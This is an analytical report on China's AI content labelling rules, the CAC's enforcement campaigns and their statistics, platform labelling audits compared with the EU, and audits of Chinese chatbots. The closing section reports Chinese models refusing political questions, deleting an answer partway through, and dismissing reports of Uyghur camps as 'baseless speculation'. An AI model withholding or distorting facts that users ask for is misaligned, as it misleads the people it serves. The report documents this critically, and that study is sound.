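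The users' duty in Article 10 of the Labelling Measures is the best of the labelling duties for testing whether the state enforces its labelling rules evenly. Article 17 of the older Provisions requires an explicit label only when a service might mislead people, so a propagandist could argue that an obviously fanciful clip did not need one. Article 10 has no such condition. It also covers people who obtain unlabelled output on request under Article 9, an option the CAC official said regulators allowed to meet the needs of industry.

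The consent rule in Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions could provide another test. It requires a company whose tool edits faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the people concerned and obtain their separate consent. The article makes no exception for satire or for foreign politicians. If a user edited Nicolás Maduro's face into a clip of his arrest without his consent, the user would appear to be at fault even if the clip pleased the Chinese government. The company would have met its duty under this article by showing the prompt.

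Neutral duties can give the state powers it may use selectively. Providers have to keep logs, put a content number in each file and verify users' identities before letting them publish. Together these measures could help the police trace an anonymous clip to its maker, whether a fraudster or a dissident.

### Undefined terms and open-ended penalties

Chen (2025), a law professor at Durham University, argues that Chinese authorities interpret vague concepts such as "public order" and "social morality" expansively, which allows "broad discretionary enforcement". The AI rules contain many similar terms. For example, they do not define fake news or harm to the nation's image, and the Labelling Measures ban the "malicious" removal of labels without defining that term.

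In many countries, courts gradually make vague laws more precise by deciding cases. Chen considers this unlikely in China, where the party controls the courts. He writes that no Chinese judgment has ever cited or interpreted the constitutional right to free speech. If he is right, someone punished by officials for harming the nation's image has little hope of getting a judge to narrow the meaning of that phrase.

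The penalties are also open-ended. For many breaches, including failure to label, the 2022 draft provided for a warning, a correction order and suspension of the business concerned until the company complied. If the company refused or the case was serious, regulators would also have imposed a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These amounts applied where no other law set a penalty. The final Provisions deleted this scale and refer officials to other laws, with heavier penalties when a breach has serious consequences. The Labelling Measures also leave penalties to other laws and regulations. Two similar failures to label could therefore lead to quite different results, depending on which agency takes the case and which law it chooses.

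The drafters had non-political reasons for some of this flexibility. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required every provider of a public generative AI service to apply for a security assessment. The final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). This change spared some companies an expensive procedure, but it replaced a clear requirement with one that depends on an official's opinion of what a service might do.

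### What the drafters wanted

The official justification for the rules is largely that they combat fraud and deception. In an explanatory note to the 2022 draft, which DigiChina reproduces in Chinese, the CAC wrote that criminals were using deep synthesis to spread illegal information, defame people and impersonate them to commit fraud. It added that such acts harmed the public and could endanger national security and social stability.

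These harms are real. Geopolitechs describes a fake picture of a child trapped under rubble that circulated after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025. During a national holiday in autumn 2024, people used AI to imitate the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, in videos that included vulgar insults and drew more than 120 million views.

Chen sees the same rules as an extension of authoritarian controls on speech. He argues that they build censorship into AI models from the start, because developers have to exclude politically sensitive material from the training data. Rules against obscenity and misinformation can serve political censorship as well as their stated purpose.

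The history of the rules supports parts of both accounts. Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a television drama. The clip went viral, and two months later a legislative subcommittee proposed a ban on using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. That August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store within days and raised fears about privacy. The CAC issued its rules on online audio and video in November. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried response to the outcry over Zao, which would explain why they were so vague about what people had to label.

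Companies influenced the next stage. In May 2020, Tencent's research institute published a report arguing that the term "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. The party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" when it called for measures that December, but the CAC adopted Tencent's term in its 2022 draft. This may have partly backfired on Tencent, because the report defined deep synthesis broadly enough to include text generation and image enhancement, and regulators ended up with rules on those too.

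The CAC knew how to control online content but had less expertise in AI, so it also relied on outside scholars. It may consult more than a hundred of them about a single regulation, and sometimes asks them to draft passages. Once a draft has passed through the CAC's bureaus and other ministries, the public can comment on it.

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, ranks control of information as the government's main motive, followed by AI's effects on society and then the wish to lead the world in AI. Sheehan considers being seen as a leader in regulation only a small bonus, because Beijing began with recommendation algorithms, which hardly featured in international debates about governing AI. This inference is reasonable and fits Zhang's view that Beijing wrote the rules mainly for an audience at home.

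Concern about fraud and privacy can explain the consent rule and most of the labelling duties, and a democratic government might have adopted similar rules. But it cannot explain why officials added language about the nation's image and approved news sources to the final text in 2022, which Chen's account explains much better.

### The algorithm registry

The registry had the same mix of motives behind it. It began with the CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see on news and video apps. In December 2016, Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, had told a business magazine that his popular news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The *People's Daily* rebutted him within days. In April 2018, after months of criticism in state media, the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

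Sheehan attributes the party's alarm to its loss of control over which stories people saw. The party had always been able to hold an editor responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao used an algorithm to choose them.

Consumer protection was also a reason for proposing a registry. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal scholar Liu Deliang then called for a registry of algorithms, so that the public and regulators could find out whether companies were manipulating search results for money. Later, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its own agencies.

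A company must file with the CAC if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". Officials seem to have read these words broadly, since the first batch of filings included apps that recommend parenting tips. Some companies had to submit more than five filings for a single app. The CAC publishes only a short version of each filing and keeps the rest private to protect trade secrets.

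The rules allow a company to file up to ten working days after launching its service. In 2023, however, regulators began withholding acceptance of generative AI filings until they were satisfied that the models were safe, although the Interim Measures had not changed the filing procedure. This is why Sheehan compares the registry to licensing. A draft standard from October 2023 would have required each training dataset to contain less than 4% objectionable material and more than 90% of a model's answers on sensitive subjects to be acceptable. It would also have limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse to answer. These thresholds would make decisions more consistent across companies, but they would do so by applying the same political test to every company.

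New York's directory lets citizens see which algorithms their government uses. The Chinese registry covers private-sector algorithms, and it gives the public a little information about companies but gives the state much more. Sheehan finds the same pattern throughout China's rules on data and AI, which give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. A foreign government using the registry to monitor a treaty could learn a good deal about commercial AI services, but should not expect it to list military systems.

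### Which exemptions the EU shares

Democracies also exempt some uses of AI from labelling. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. It also requires "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. As Sekwenz (2026) notes in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, the Act's definition of a deployer expressly includes public authorities.

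| Subject | Chinese rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Not mentioned as a group | Named among the deployers who must disclose |
| Criminal investigations | No express exemption from labelling | Exempt where the law authorises the use |
| News | Separate state rules take precedence; reposted AI news must come from approved sources | Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility |
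| Art and satire | Separate state rules on the arts take precedence; satire has no protection | Deepfakes still need disclosure, but in a way that does not spoil the work |
| Political content | Must not harm the nation's image | No equivalent in the labelling article |

The EU is more open than China about exempting the state. Its AI Act makes an exception for criminal investigations and does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Leaving military AI out of domestic rules is therefore not unique to authoritarian countries, and a negotiator can infer little from it about whether a government would accept limits on military AI.

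Both the EU and China give news special treatment, but on different terms. In the EU, a publisher qualifies by reviewing AI-generated text and taking responsibility for it, regardless of whether it supports or criticises the government. In China, the treatment of reposted AI news depends on whether the authorities recognise its source. This preference for approved sources and the ban on harming the nation's image most clearly distinguish the Chinese rules.

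Both the Chinese and European rules use vague terms. Sekwenz finds it unclear how much AI editing triggers the European duty, since minor changes such as colour correction may not count. She also cites a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok, in which 37.3% of the videos examined contained benign information but carried a label, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had none. Labelling can evidently be inconsistent even when no censor directs it. The European uncertainty is mostly about how much AI has altered the content and whether the content could deceive people. A Chinese official may also have to decide whether it is politically correct.

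### From permission to practice

A rule's wording can show that officials are allowed to discriminate, but not that they do. One regulator could enforce the ban on fake news against every fabricated report, while another, applying the same article, could spare reports that praised the government. Officials could also enforce a neutrally worded rule selectively, for example by applying the users' duty to declare AI content only to people they disliked.

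The registry shows the risk of assuming that practice is as strict or as lenient as the text suggests. Someone who had read only the Interim Measures would have expected a simple filing procedure and missed the approval process that officials were running in 2023.

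## What official enforcement records show

After a campaign to enforce China's AI content rules, the CAC usually announces how many posts it removed and how many accounts it penalised, and describes some cases to warn others. These announcements show that enforcement happens on a large scale. They are much less useful for judging whether the CAC enforces the rules evenly, because it chooses what to count and which cases to publicise.

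### The campaigns and their totals

Campaign-style enforcement is older than the AI rules. In 2018 the CAC erased 9,800 accounts of independent news providers for offences including falsifying party history and slandering heroes, according to BusinessWorld's *China scours social media, erases thousands of accounts*. Cui (2023) reported in *Cyberspace cleanup targets rumormongering accounts* that a campaign against rumours and impostors closed another 66,600 accounts in two months. Since 2025 the CAC has run similar campaigns against the misuse of AI.

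| Date | Main targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Misuse of AI tools, including unregistered services and face or voice cloning | About 3,500 AI products, 960,000 items, 3,700 accounts |
| 12 February 2026 | AI content posted without a label | 13,421 accounts, 543,000 items |
| 28 April 2026 | Labelling failures by ByteDance's Jianying (CapCut), Maoxiang and Jimeng (Dreamina) | Regulatory interviews, correction orders, warnings |
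| 3 May 2026 | News without sources, unlabelled AI content, unmarked fiction | More than 98,000 accounts |
| April to July 2026 (phase one) | Unregistered AI models, weak safety filters, tampering with training data, missing labels | 14,000 AI products, over 6 million items, 26,000 accounts |
| July to September 2026 (phase two) | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, fake engagement | 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts, 2,400 websites and apps |

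The September figures must cover phase two alone, since 5.61 million is less than the 6 million items the CAC reported in July. If the CAC counted nothing twice, the two phases removed about 11.6 million items and penalised 75,000 accounts, 12 times as many items and 20 times as many accounts as in the 2025 campaign. Tougher enforcement may explain part of the increase, but the 2026 campaign also lasted about twice as long and had more content to police. Chinese output of AI audio and video clips rose 14-fold in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

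Several other tallies overlap with those in the table. TechNode (2026) reported the February figures, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* gives their date, which was just before the Lunar New Year holiday. Asia Business Daily's *China Expands Crackdown and Sanctions in All-Out War Against Illegal AI Content* describes a holiday clean-up that removed 708,000 items, and OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026) adds nearly 40,000 accounts to that total. In May, Xinhua reported that the authorities had removed 520,000 short videos and penalised 68,000 accounts since January. Some posts and accounts probably appear in more than one tally, so adding the tallies together would exaggerate the total.

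Local figures are hard to reconcile with the national totals. TechNode (2025) reported that Shanghai's regulators had removed more than 820,000 posts and 2,700 AI agents by 12 June 2025. If the national totals include these removals, Shanghai accounted for 85% of the items and the rest of the country for only 140,000. Several large platforms are based in Shanghai, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, but ByteDance is based in Beijing and Tencent in Shenzhen. Either enforcement was extremely concentrated in Shanghai or local offices count differently.

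It is also unclear what happened to the penalised accounts. The CAC usually uses the word *chuzhi*, meaning "dealt with", which can cover anything from a temporary restriction to permanent closure. Translators often choose a harsher word. The CAC wrote in its July notice, *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), that it had dealt with more than 26,000 accounts. Wang (2026) wrote in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, a German-language article on a Chinese state website, that the CAC had blocked them.

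### Why the CAC penalised 98,000 accounts

News reports differ on why China removed 98,000 accounts in spring 2026, the largest total of that season. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes every case to AI content without proper labels. Asia Business Daily, relying on a Korean news agency's account of a *China Daily* article, reported that the accounts had published news without disclosing their sources.

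The CAC's statement of 3 May cited accounts for failing to name their sources, failing to label AI-generated content and failing to mark fictional or staged scenes, according to MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026). Li (2026), in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*, lists the same three grounds. Neither report divides the total of 98,000 among them, so it cannot be used as a count of penalties for unlabelled AI content.

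Most of the examples were not political. They included unlabelled AI videos of dogs cooking and of primates protecting their young from crocodiles, along with staged scenes of customers discriminating against delivery drivers. Regulators evidently apply the labelling duty to trivial clips at least sometimes. But MLex notes that the offending posts also dealt with politics and other sensitive topics, and these examples may not be typical of the other 98,000 cases.

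### Whom the published cases protect

The fullest set of examples is in the notice that ended phase two, which Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reproduces. It describes 23 accounts and four AI platforms in seven groups. Police and military notices add cases about companies and soldiers. Sorted by victim, the cases look like this:

| Victim | Offence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers and older people | Fraud and false advertising | AI-made presenters selling goods with false claims |
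| Public figures | Impersonation | Face-swapped clips of them kissing or dancing, used for marketing |
| Minors | Exploitation or harmful content | AI clips of pregnant children; chatbots with sexual content |
| Companies | Damage to reputation | Fake video of a crash involving a branded car |
| The armed forces | Falsehood or ridicule | AI soldiers dancing provocatively with merit certificates |
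| The general public | Disaster rumours | Invented scenes of disasters and rescues |
| Literary classics | Distortion | Lurid new plots for *Journey to the West* |
| Revolutionary heroes and party history | Slander or falsification | Accounts erased in 2018, before the AI rules |

Fraud, impersonation and the sexual exploitation of children would also be illegal in a democracy, but protecting the army from ridicule and classic novels from tasteless adaptations is more distinctive. The CAC said at the start of the 2026 campaign that it would pursue "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

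Companies receive a lot of protection too. MLex's *China targets AI-generated false business content in new campaign* (2026) reported that the CAC began a two-month campaign in June 2026 against AI-generated falsehoods about businesses and smears against entrepreneurs. In August the police released 14 cases of rumours that harmed companies. In one case, a man falsely claimed that a carmaker's genuine video was made with AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that most of those involved received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges.

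The published AI cases include almost no critics of the government. None of the seven groups in the September notice concerns criticism of the party or its policies. The cases are therefore evidence that China enforces its rules against fraudsters, but provide little evidence that it enforces them hard against dissenters. Dissenters may be missing because censors stop their clips before anyone sees them, or because police use other laws against them. The authorities also have a reason not to announce that they punished a joke about the leadership, since the announcement would draw attention to the joke.

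In all seven groups, the CAC describes some harm beyond a missing label, such as deception or vulgarity. The cases therefore do not allow a like-for-like comparison of how officials apply the labelling duty.

### State outlets and patriotic accounts

The cases that Xinhua, Global Times and *China Daily* reported from these campaigns include no penalty against a state broadcaster or a party body. Even enforcement might produce an occasional one, so the absence fits the critics' account. But the records would probably look much the same if officials did discipline state media.

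The 98,000 accounts penalised in May were all "self-media", a Chinese term for people and small operators who publish on social media but are not recognised news institutions, so no state newspaper could have been among them. In its September notice, the CAC described only about one in 2,100 of the accounts penalised in phase two, replaced part of each account's name with asterisks and did not identify the owners.

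Government accounts have a separate inspection system. Officials in the northern city of Datong checked 88 government social media accounts in the first quarter of 2025 and passed all of them, according to the Datong Municipal Government Office (2025). They used indicators the central government issued in 2019 and found mainly administrative problems, such as out-of-date content. An AI labelling breach by a city government might therefore lead to an internal correction and never appear in a CAC notice. But this system covers government websites and accounts, so it does not explain why party newspapers and the state broadcaster are absent from the notices.

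The CAC has punished private accounts that post patriotic content. In October 2024 it announced the closure of accounts that had spread false military stories (Jiang, 2024, *Fact-distorting internet users face the music*). Two WeChat accounts had claimed that Chinese naval vessels sank four foreign warships, and others had invented a 12-hour electronic war in the South China Sea. The CAC accused some of the accounts of exploiting patriotic feeling. These cases were not about AI labels.

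A more recent notice supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the CAC penalised 3,704 self-media accounts for failing to give proper sources for news, according to Xinhua's *网信部门严管“自媒体”未规范标注信息来源行为* (2026). One was a military-themed Bilibili account, which the CAC grouped with accounts that had used headlines such as "thunderous strike" over foreign news footage and distorted the events.

The 2024 notice also contains the clearest sign of unequal treatment in these records. Besides the accounts that invented a naval victory, the CAC condemned accounts that had complained about the cost of the army and called for cutting 200,000 troops to relieve the budget. It described the complaint as a rumour. If the notice summarises these posts fairly, suggesting a smaller army was enough for critics to be condemned, whereas the patriotic accounts had made up a battle.

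Cases like the naval story also show why the theory of political favour is hard to disprove. A false report of a sea battle flatters China but could frighten the public or cause a diplomatic incident, so a defender of the theory can say that it never served the regime. The same argument could explain away any punished patriotic clip. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to decide which clips served the regime before learning which ones the authorities had punished.

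### The missing denominator

A removal total means little without the number of items the authorities could have removed. OCPL's figure is that Chinese users upload 130 million videos a day, or about 7.9 billion in two months. The 960,000 items removed in the 2025 campaign equal about 0.012% of that. ChinaTalk made a similar comparison for February 2026, but used daily uploads to TikTok and Meta, whose platforms the CAC does not police.

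The percentage is misleading even with Chinese uploads as the base, because most of those videos were ordinary recordings that did not require labels. The 960,000 items also included offences unrelated to labelling.

According to Xinhua, China produced more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, an average of about 334 million every two months. The removals equal 0.29% of that average, which is 24 times the first estimate, which used a broader base. Even this base is too broad, because many of the clips carried labels and others never appeared online. It may also be too high for the spring of 2025, because output was growing quickly.

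The enforcement rate should be the share of AI-generated items posted without a required label that the authorities or platforms acted against. Suppose that a tenth of the 334 million clips lacked a required label, and that half of the 960,000 removals concerned such clips. The rate would then be 480,000 out of 33.4 million, or 1.4%, more than a hundred times the first estimate. Both assumptions are invented, but they show how much the rate depends on numbers that the CAC does not publish.

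Nobody knows how many unlabelled AI clips platforms carry, because their records omit the clips they fail to recognise. Platforms could estimate the total by having people examine a random sample of uploads, although even careful reviewers would struggle to identify real footage that AI had partly altered. OCPL points out that China has no binding, measurable standard for how well platforms must detect AI content, so they are under little pressure to find out. Outside researchers can check only small samples.

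The numerator is also incomplete, because the CAC's totals evidently leave out much of the policing that platforms do themselves. Between January and April 2026, Xiaohongshu, also known as Rednote, dealt with more than 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake posts made with AI, according to OCPL. That is about eight times as many accounts as the CAC's largest nationwide total that spring. Asia Business Daily reported that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, removed 538,000 AI videos for copyright infringement in roughly the same period.

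Even a reliable overall rate would not show whether enforcement was politically biased. If platforms carried 10,000 unlabelled clips that flattered the government and 1,000 that mocked it, and regulators penalised 100 of each, the published cases would look balanced even though regulators were ten times as likely to penalise a mocking clip.

### Large firms, start-ups and deterrence

Selective enforcement could take forms other than political favour. The phrase "selective and uneven", sometimes applied to Chinese AI enforcement, has no clear original source. The closest match is a remark about company size by Qiheng Chen of the Asia Society, an American policy organisation. He told the news site Domino Theory that Chinese regulators enforce the rules selectively, scrutinising large AI firms more strictly than start-ups. They know that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies,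 and they think that if the big platforms obey, regulators need not worry about the "small potatoes".

This claim is about company size, so it isn't evidence that officials spare pro-government content. It also goes against the suspicion that Beijing is most lenient with its most valuable technology companies. The three apps penalized in April 2026 all belonged to ByteDance, which fits Qiheng Chen's description. The CAC's July notice fits it too, since the agency mentioned the younger AI developers DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax only to praise their safety measures.

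Some small operators do face enforcement. Few of the 14,000 AI products in the July total can have been well-known apps, and the CAC's September examples included four obscure platforms whose chatbots produced sexual content. But the July total also counts AI agents, which members of the public can build on a large company's platform, so the number of small companies involved is unclear. Qiheng Chen's account is a plausible expert judgement, but the totals cannot confirm or refute it without a breakdown by firm size.

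Leniency towards start-ups could leave a serious gap in a treaty. A small company has little effect on how much unlabelled video circulates, but it may still build a powerful AI model. DeepSeek was less than two years old when its models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. A regulator that concentrates on companies with large audiences might overlook the developer that matters most to the treaty.

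OCPL offers a more charitable explanation for uneven enforcement, which is that regulators tolerate some non-compliance and use recurring campaigns to stop it from growing. This can be a sensible way to use limited staff. If creators label their clips only when they see at least a 2% chance of a penalty, regulators who spread their effort over ten kinds of offence might catch 0.5% of offenders in each and deter nobody. By putting everyone on one kind of offence for two months, they could catch 5% and make creators cautious. Publicising a few cases may make the risk seem higher, and moving on to another offence without warning may keep people nervous for longer.

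It is unclear how well this works. In early June 2026, more than a month into the new campaign, OCPL's researcher still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu. There might have been far more without the campaign, but nobody measured how common they were beforehand.

Enforcement campaigns meant to deter can also be politically biased. Limited capacity explains why officials concentrate on a few offences at a time, but not why they choose those offences. In 2026 the authorities chose to protect companies, children, classic literature and the army's reputation. They did not announce a campaign against AI clips that ridicule foreign governments. Even if officials enforced each campaign impartially, the choice of themes could still serve the party's interests.

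### What self-published totals can prove

The CAC's figures are credible evidence of administrative reach. The authorities can make ByteDance change its products, app stores retest apps and platforms across the country tighten their filters within weeks. Xinhua's account of phase two names ten major platforms that strengthened their detection systems. This conclusion would hold even if the totals were inflated, because companies and users can see many of the effects for themselves.

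The size of the totals is less reliable. The CAC does not define an "item", and no independent body audits its counts. Local officials who want to impress their superiors have a reason to report large numbers, and might count every copy of the same clip. A rise from one campaign to the next could reflect more violations, more effort or a new way of counting.

Phase one's checks on AI developers may be the most useful part of the record for a government considering a treaty. The CAC checked whether companies had registered their large AI models, examined the safety of their training data and removed nine open-source datasets. But it did not report how many models it inspected, how many were unregistered or whether it made any developer stop work.

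## What audits of platforms and chatbots show

Official records cover the AI clips that the authorities caught. Independent researchers can browse Chinese platforms as ordinary users do and look for clips the authorities missed. They can also ask Chinese chatbots political questions. So far, they have tested the chatbots much more carefully than the labels on AI content.

### Two checks of Chinese platforms

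At least two writers have looked for unlabelled AI videos since the Labelling Measures took effect. One, writing for ChinaTalk, found "an abundance" of them in February 2026. Some videos on Xiaohongshu mixed real and artificial footage, such as a real hill or building beneath clouds that morphed unnaturally. The other, writing for OCPL, checked Xiaohongshu and WeChat in June, with the same result. Neither writer reported how many videos they watched, what they searched for, or how many of the AI videos had labels.

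These checks show that unlabelled clips are easy to find, which would be true even if labelling worked well. China produced roughly 5.5 million AI clips a day in 2025. If they were all posted and 95% carried labels, about 270,000 unlabelled clips would still appear each day.

Both writers also judged by eye which clips were artificial, so they would have missed the most convincing fakes, which matter most to a rule against deception. Neither counted the clips by political slant.

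OCPL also found that platforms mistake human work for AI output. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that their own writing gets flagged, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove they made it without AI. A platform that searches harder for unlabelled AI content will usually flag more human work by mistake, which gives it a reason to stop short of full enforcement.

Platforms also have different commercial interests. Xiaohongshu wants its users to feel they are dealing with other people, so it warns that it will limit the reach of unlabelled AI posts and may suspend repeat offenders. OCPL suggests that platforms whose revenue depends on traffic may tolerate more AI content. ChinaTalk adds that no platform wants to be the strictest while its rivals allow more content. If a patriotic clip stays up on one platform and a satirical one disappears from another, the platforms'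 different commercial interests may be the reason.

### Labelling under EU law

Platforms in democracies also miss a lot of AI content. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube against the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists labelling deepfakes as one way large platforms can reduce risks to society. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts, using 15 keywords on sensitive subjects, such as "war" and "flood", and five about AI itself. Three of the researchers examined 500 randomly selected posts by hand.

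The researchers judged 75 of the 500 posts to be deepfakes, meaning realistic artificial content that could pass as genuine. Of the 43 deepfakes found through searches on sensitive subjects, only 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. With so few cases, the true labelling rate for such content could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as artificial only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the best fakes.

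In a second test, they avoided that problem by generating 17 realistic images and videos themselves with ten AI tools. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), with rates ranging from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram. Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of their AI origin, so the platforms often failed to act on this evidence. The platforms also removed most of these signs after upload, which makes a file harder to identify as AI-generated when somebody downloads and reposts it.

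Three of the tools came from Chinese companies: ByteDance's CapCut, Kuaishou's Kling and Alibaba's HappyHorse. All three wrote AI metadata into their files, yet the platforms labelled only one of seven Kling uploads. Chinese platforms also have difficulty labelling clips from American tools.

Earlier audits of Western-market platforms found similar gaps. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that 58% of the AI content it found on TikTok had no label in a first round of data collection, and 41% in a second. A journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated items on five platforms for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, and the platforms labeled them inconsistently. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that when users break disclosure rules, only a few platforms do more than add the missing label.

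Nobody has repeated the EU audit on Chinese platforms, so it is unknown whether they label more or less AI content than platforms in the EU. But the audit found many unlabelled clips under a democratic legal system too, so unlabelled clips in China are not by themselves evidence of political favour. Chinese platforms could still fairly be expected to do better, because China's rules require them to label AI content, while the Digital Services Act only recommends it.

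### AI content from the state

A clip that a state body had posted without the required label would be stronger evidence. Four cases might qualify, but the published reports on three of them don't specify whether the content was labelled.

| Content | Who made it | Labelled? | Did China's labelling rules reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of wartime soldiers, August 2025 | Unknown; state outlets reposted them | Unknown | Probably, under the 2019 audio-video rules |
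| Animation about the Iran war, March 2026 | State broadcaster CCTV | Unknown | Yes, when CCTV posted it on a Chinese platform, unless a special rule took precedence |
| AI news anchors, May 2026 | Hunan Economic Television | Yes | Online copies only |
| Pro-unification students, January 2026 | Unidentified "Chinese actors" | Unknown | Only if posted in mainland China |

*Weibo's Summer of War Memories* (Koetse, 2025) describes clips in which soldiers who died in the Second World War ask whether China won and whether their sacrifice was worth it. Semafor illustrated its article with a screenshot credited to the Communist Youth League's Central Committee. The clips appeared shortly before the Labelling Measures took effect, but the 2019 audio-video rules were already in force. OCPL describes the labelling duty under those rules as covering unreal video that people disseminated as well as video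 they made. On that reading, the outlets that reposted the clips may have had a duty to label them.

The Star's *China's state media turns to social media and AI* (2026) describes a five-minute animated film by CCTV in the style of martial arts movies. In it, a white eagle representing the United States attacks a group of Persian cats, who vow to fight on and close a trade route. The official news agency Xinhua released AI clips of its own in February and March, including a music video in which an eagle sings about taking whatever it wants. No viewer would mistake these for real footage, but the users' duty to declare AI content covers fanciful clips too. Anyone with access to CCTV's original post on a Chinese platform could check whether it complied.

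Hunan Economic Television, which the provincial party committee's propaganda office controls, introduced two AI-generated newsreaders on 4 May under the label "AI generated". Viewers were outraged because they thought AI had produced the news as well. Two days later the station added that only the images were artificial, according to China Media Project. This is a clear case of a state broadcaster labelling its AI content, but the complaints caused by the label also show why a broadcaster might prefer not to.

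OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Deepfake Videos for Political Propaganda Targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes videos in which invented schoolgirls with realistic Taiwanese accents called for unification with China. Taiwanese viewers ridiculed the videos because the girls claimed to attend a school that admits only boys. The entry is a machine-written summary that does not name a platform or connect the videos to a particular state body. Li (2024), writing for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, had earlier reported similar AI videos in which Taiwanese influencers praised a Chinese military drill. If the makers posted such videos only on foreign platforms, the Chinese rules probably did not cover them.

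Content that flatters China sometimes carries an AI label. DW traced a clip of Chinese robots firing rifles to a Bilibili user who had marked such a video as AI-generated and for entertainment only. People abroad then shared the clip as real.

These cases are a tiny part of what the state publishes. In *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected videos that party and state bodies posted on Douyin between June 2020 and June 2021. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a Stanford University summary, gives totals of 18,684 accounts and 5.14 million videos. The paper's own account totals vary, partly because some accounts posted nothing that year. Police and other security bodies ran about 33% of the accounts, state media 24% and propaganda departments 12%.

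Responsibility for a missing label is harder to assign because these accounts share each other's videos. When a central account and a local one posted the same video, the local account had posted it first in 55% of cases. A national outlet that shares an unlabelled AI clip may therefore have taken it from a city's police or fire service. The study predates the boom in AI video and did not count AI clips, so the share of unlabelled AI clips that come from state accounts is unknown.

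Lu and colleagues also mention cases that the national enforcement notices leave out. The internet regulator in Anhui province "summoned and educated" the operators of several accounts for spreading inappropriate content. Some of those accounts had names that only state bodies may use, such as one for traffic in the city of Hefei. These cases did not concern AI labels, and reprimanding a local traffic account does the party very little harm. But they show that officials sometimes discipline state accounts without announcing it nationally.

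### What chatbots refuse to say

Audits of chatbots test compliance with a different part of the rules. The Interim Measures bar AI services from generating content that could incite subversion or harm the nation's image, so a Chinese chatbot that will not discuss a banned subject is following the rules.

The best of these audits is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2). The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and the American models 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese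 LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

A poorly built chatbot might refuse many questions for reasons unrelated to politics. Pan and Xu therefore also looked at less sensitive questions, and found a smaller gap between Chinese and foreign models. They conclude that differences in technology and markets cannot fully explain the refusals. This is good evidence of political control, though the models are now old. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and several of the models date from about then.

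Refusals are only part of the censorship. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Qwen answered a question about the detention of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, but called reports of concentration camps "baseless speculation". DeepSeek began to list China's Nobel laureates, then deleted the whole answer when it started to write the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Peace Prize. This suggests a separate filter checks the text as the model produces it. The organisation, which campaigns for press freedom, gives no refusal rates and tested no non-Chinese models, so its examples are better evidence of how the censorship works than of how common it is.

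*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either language.

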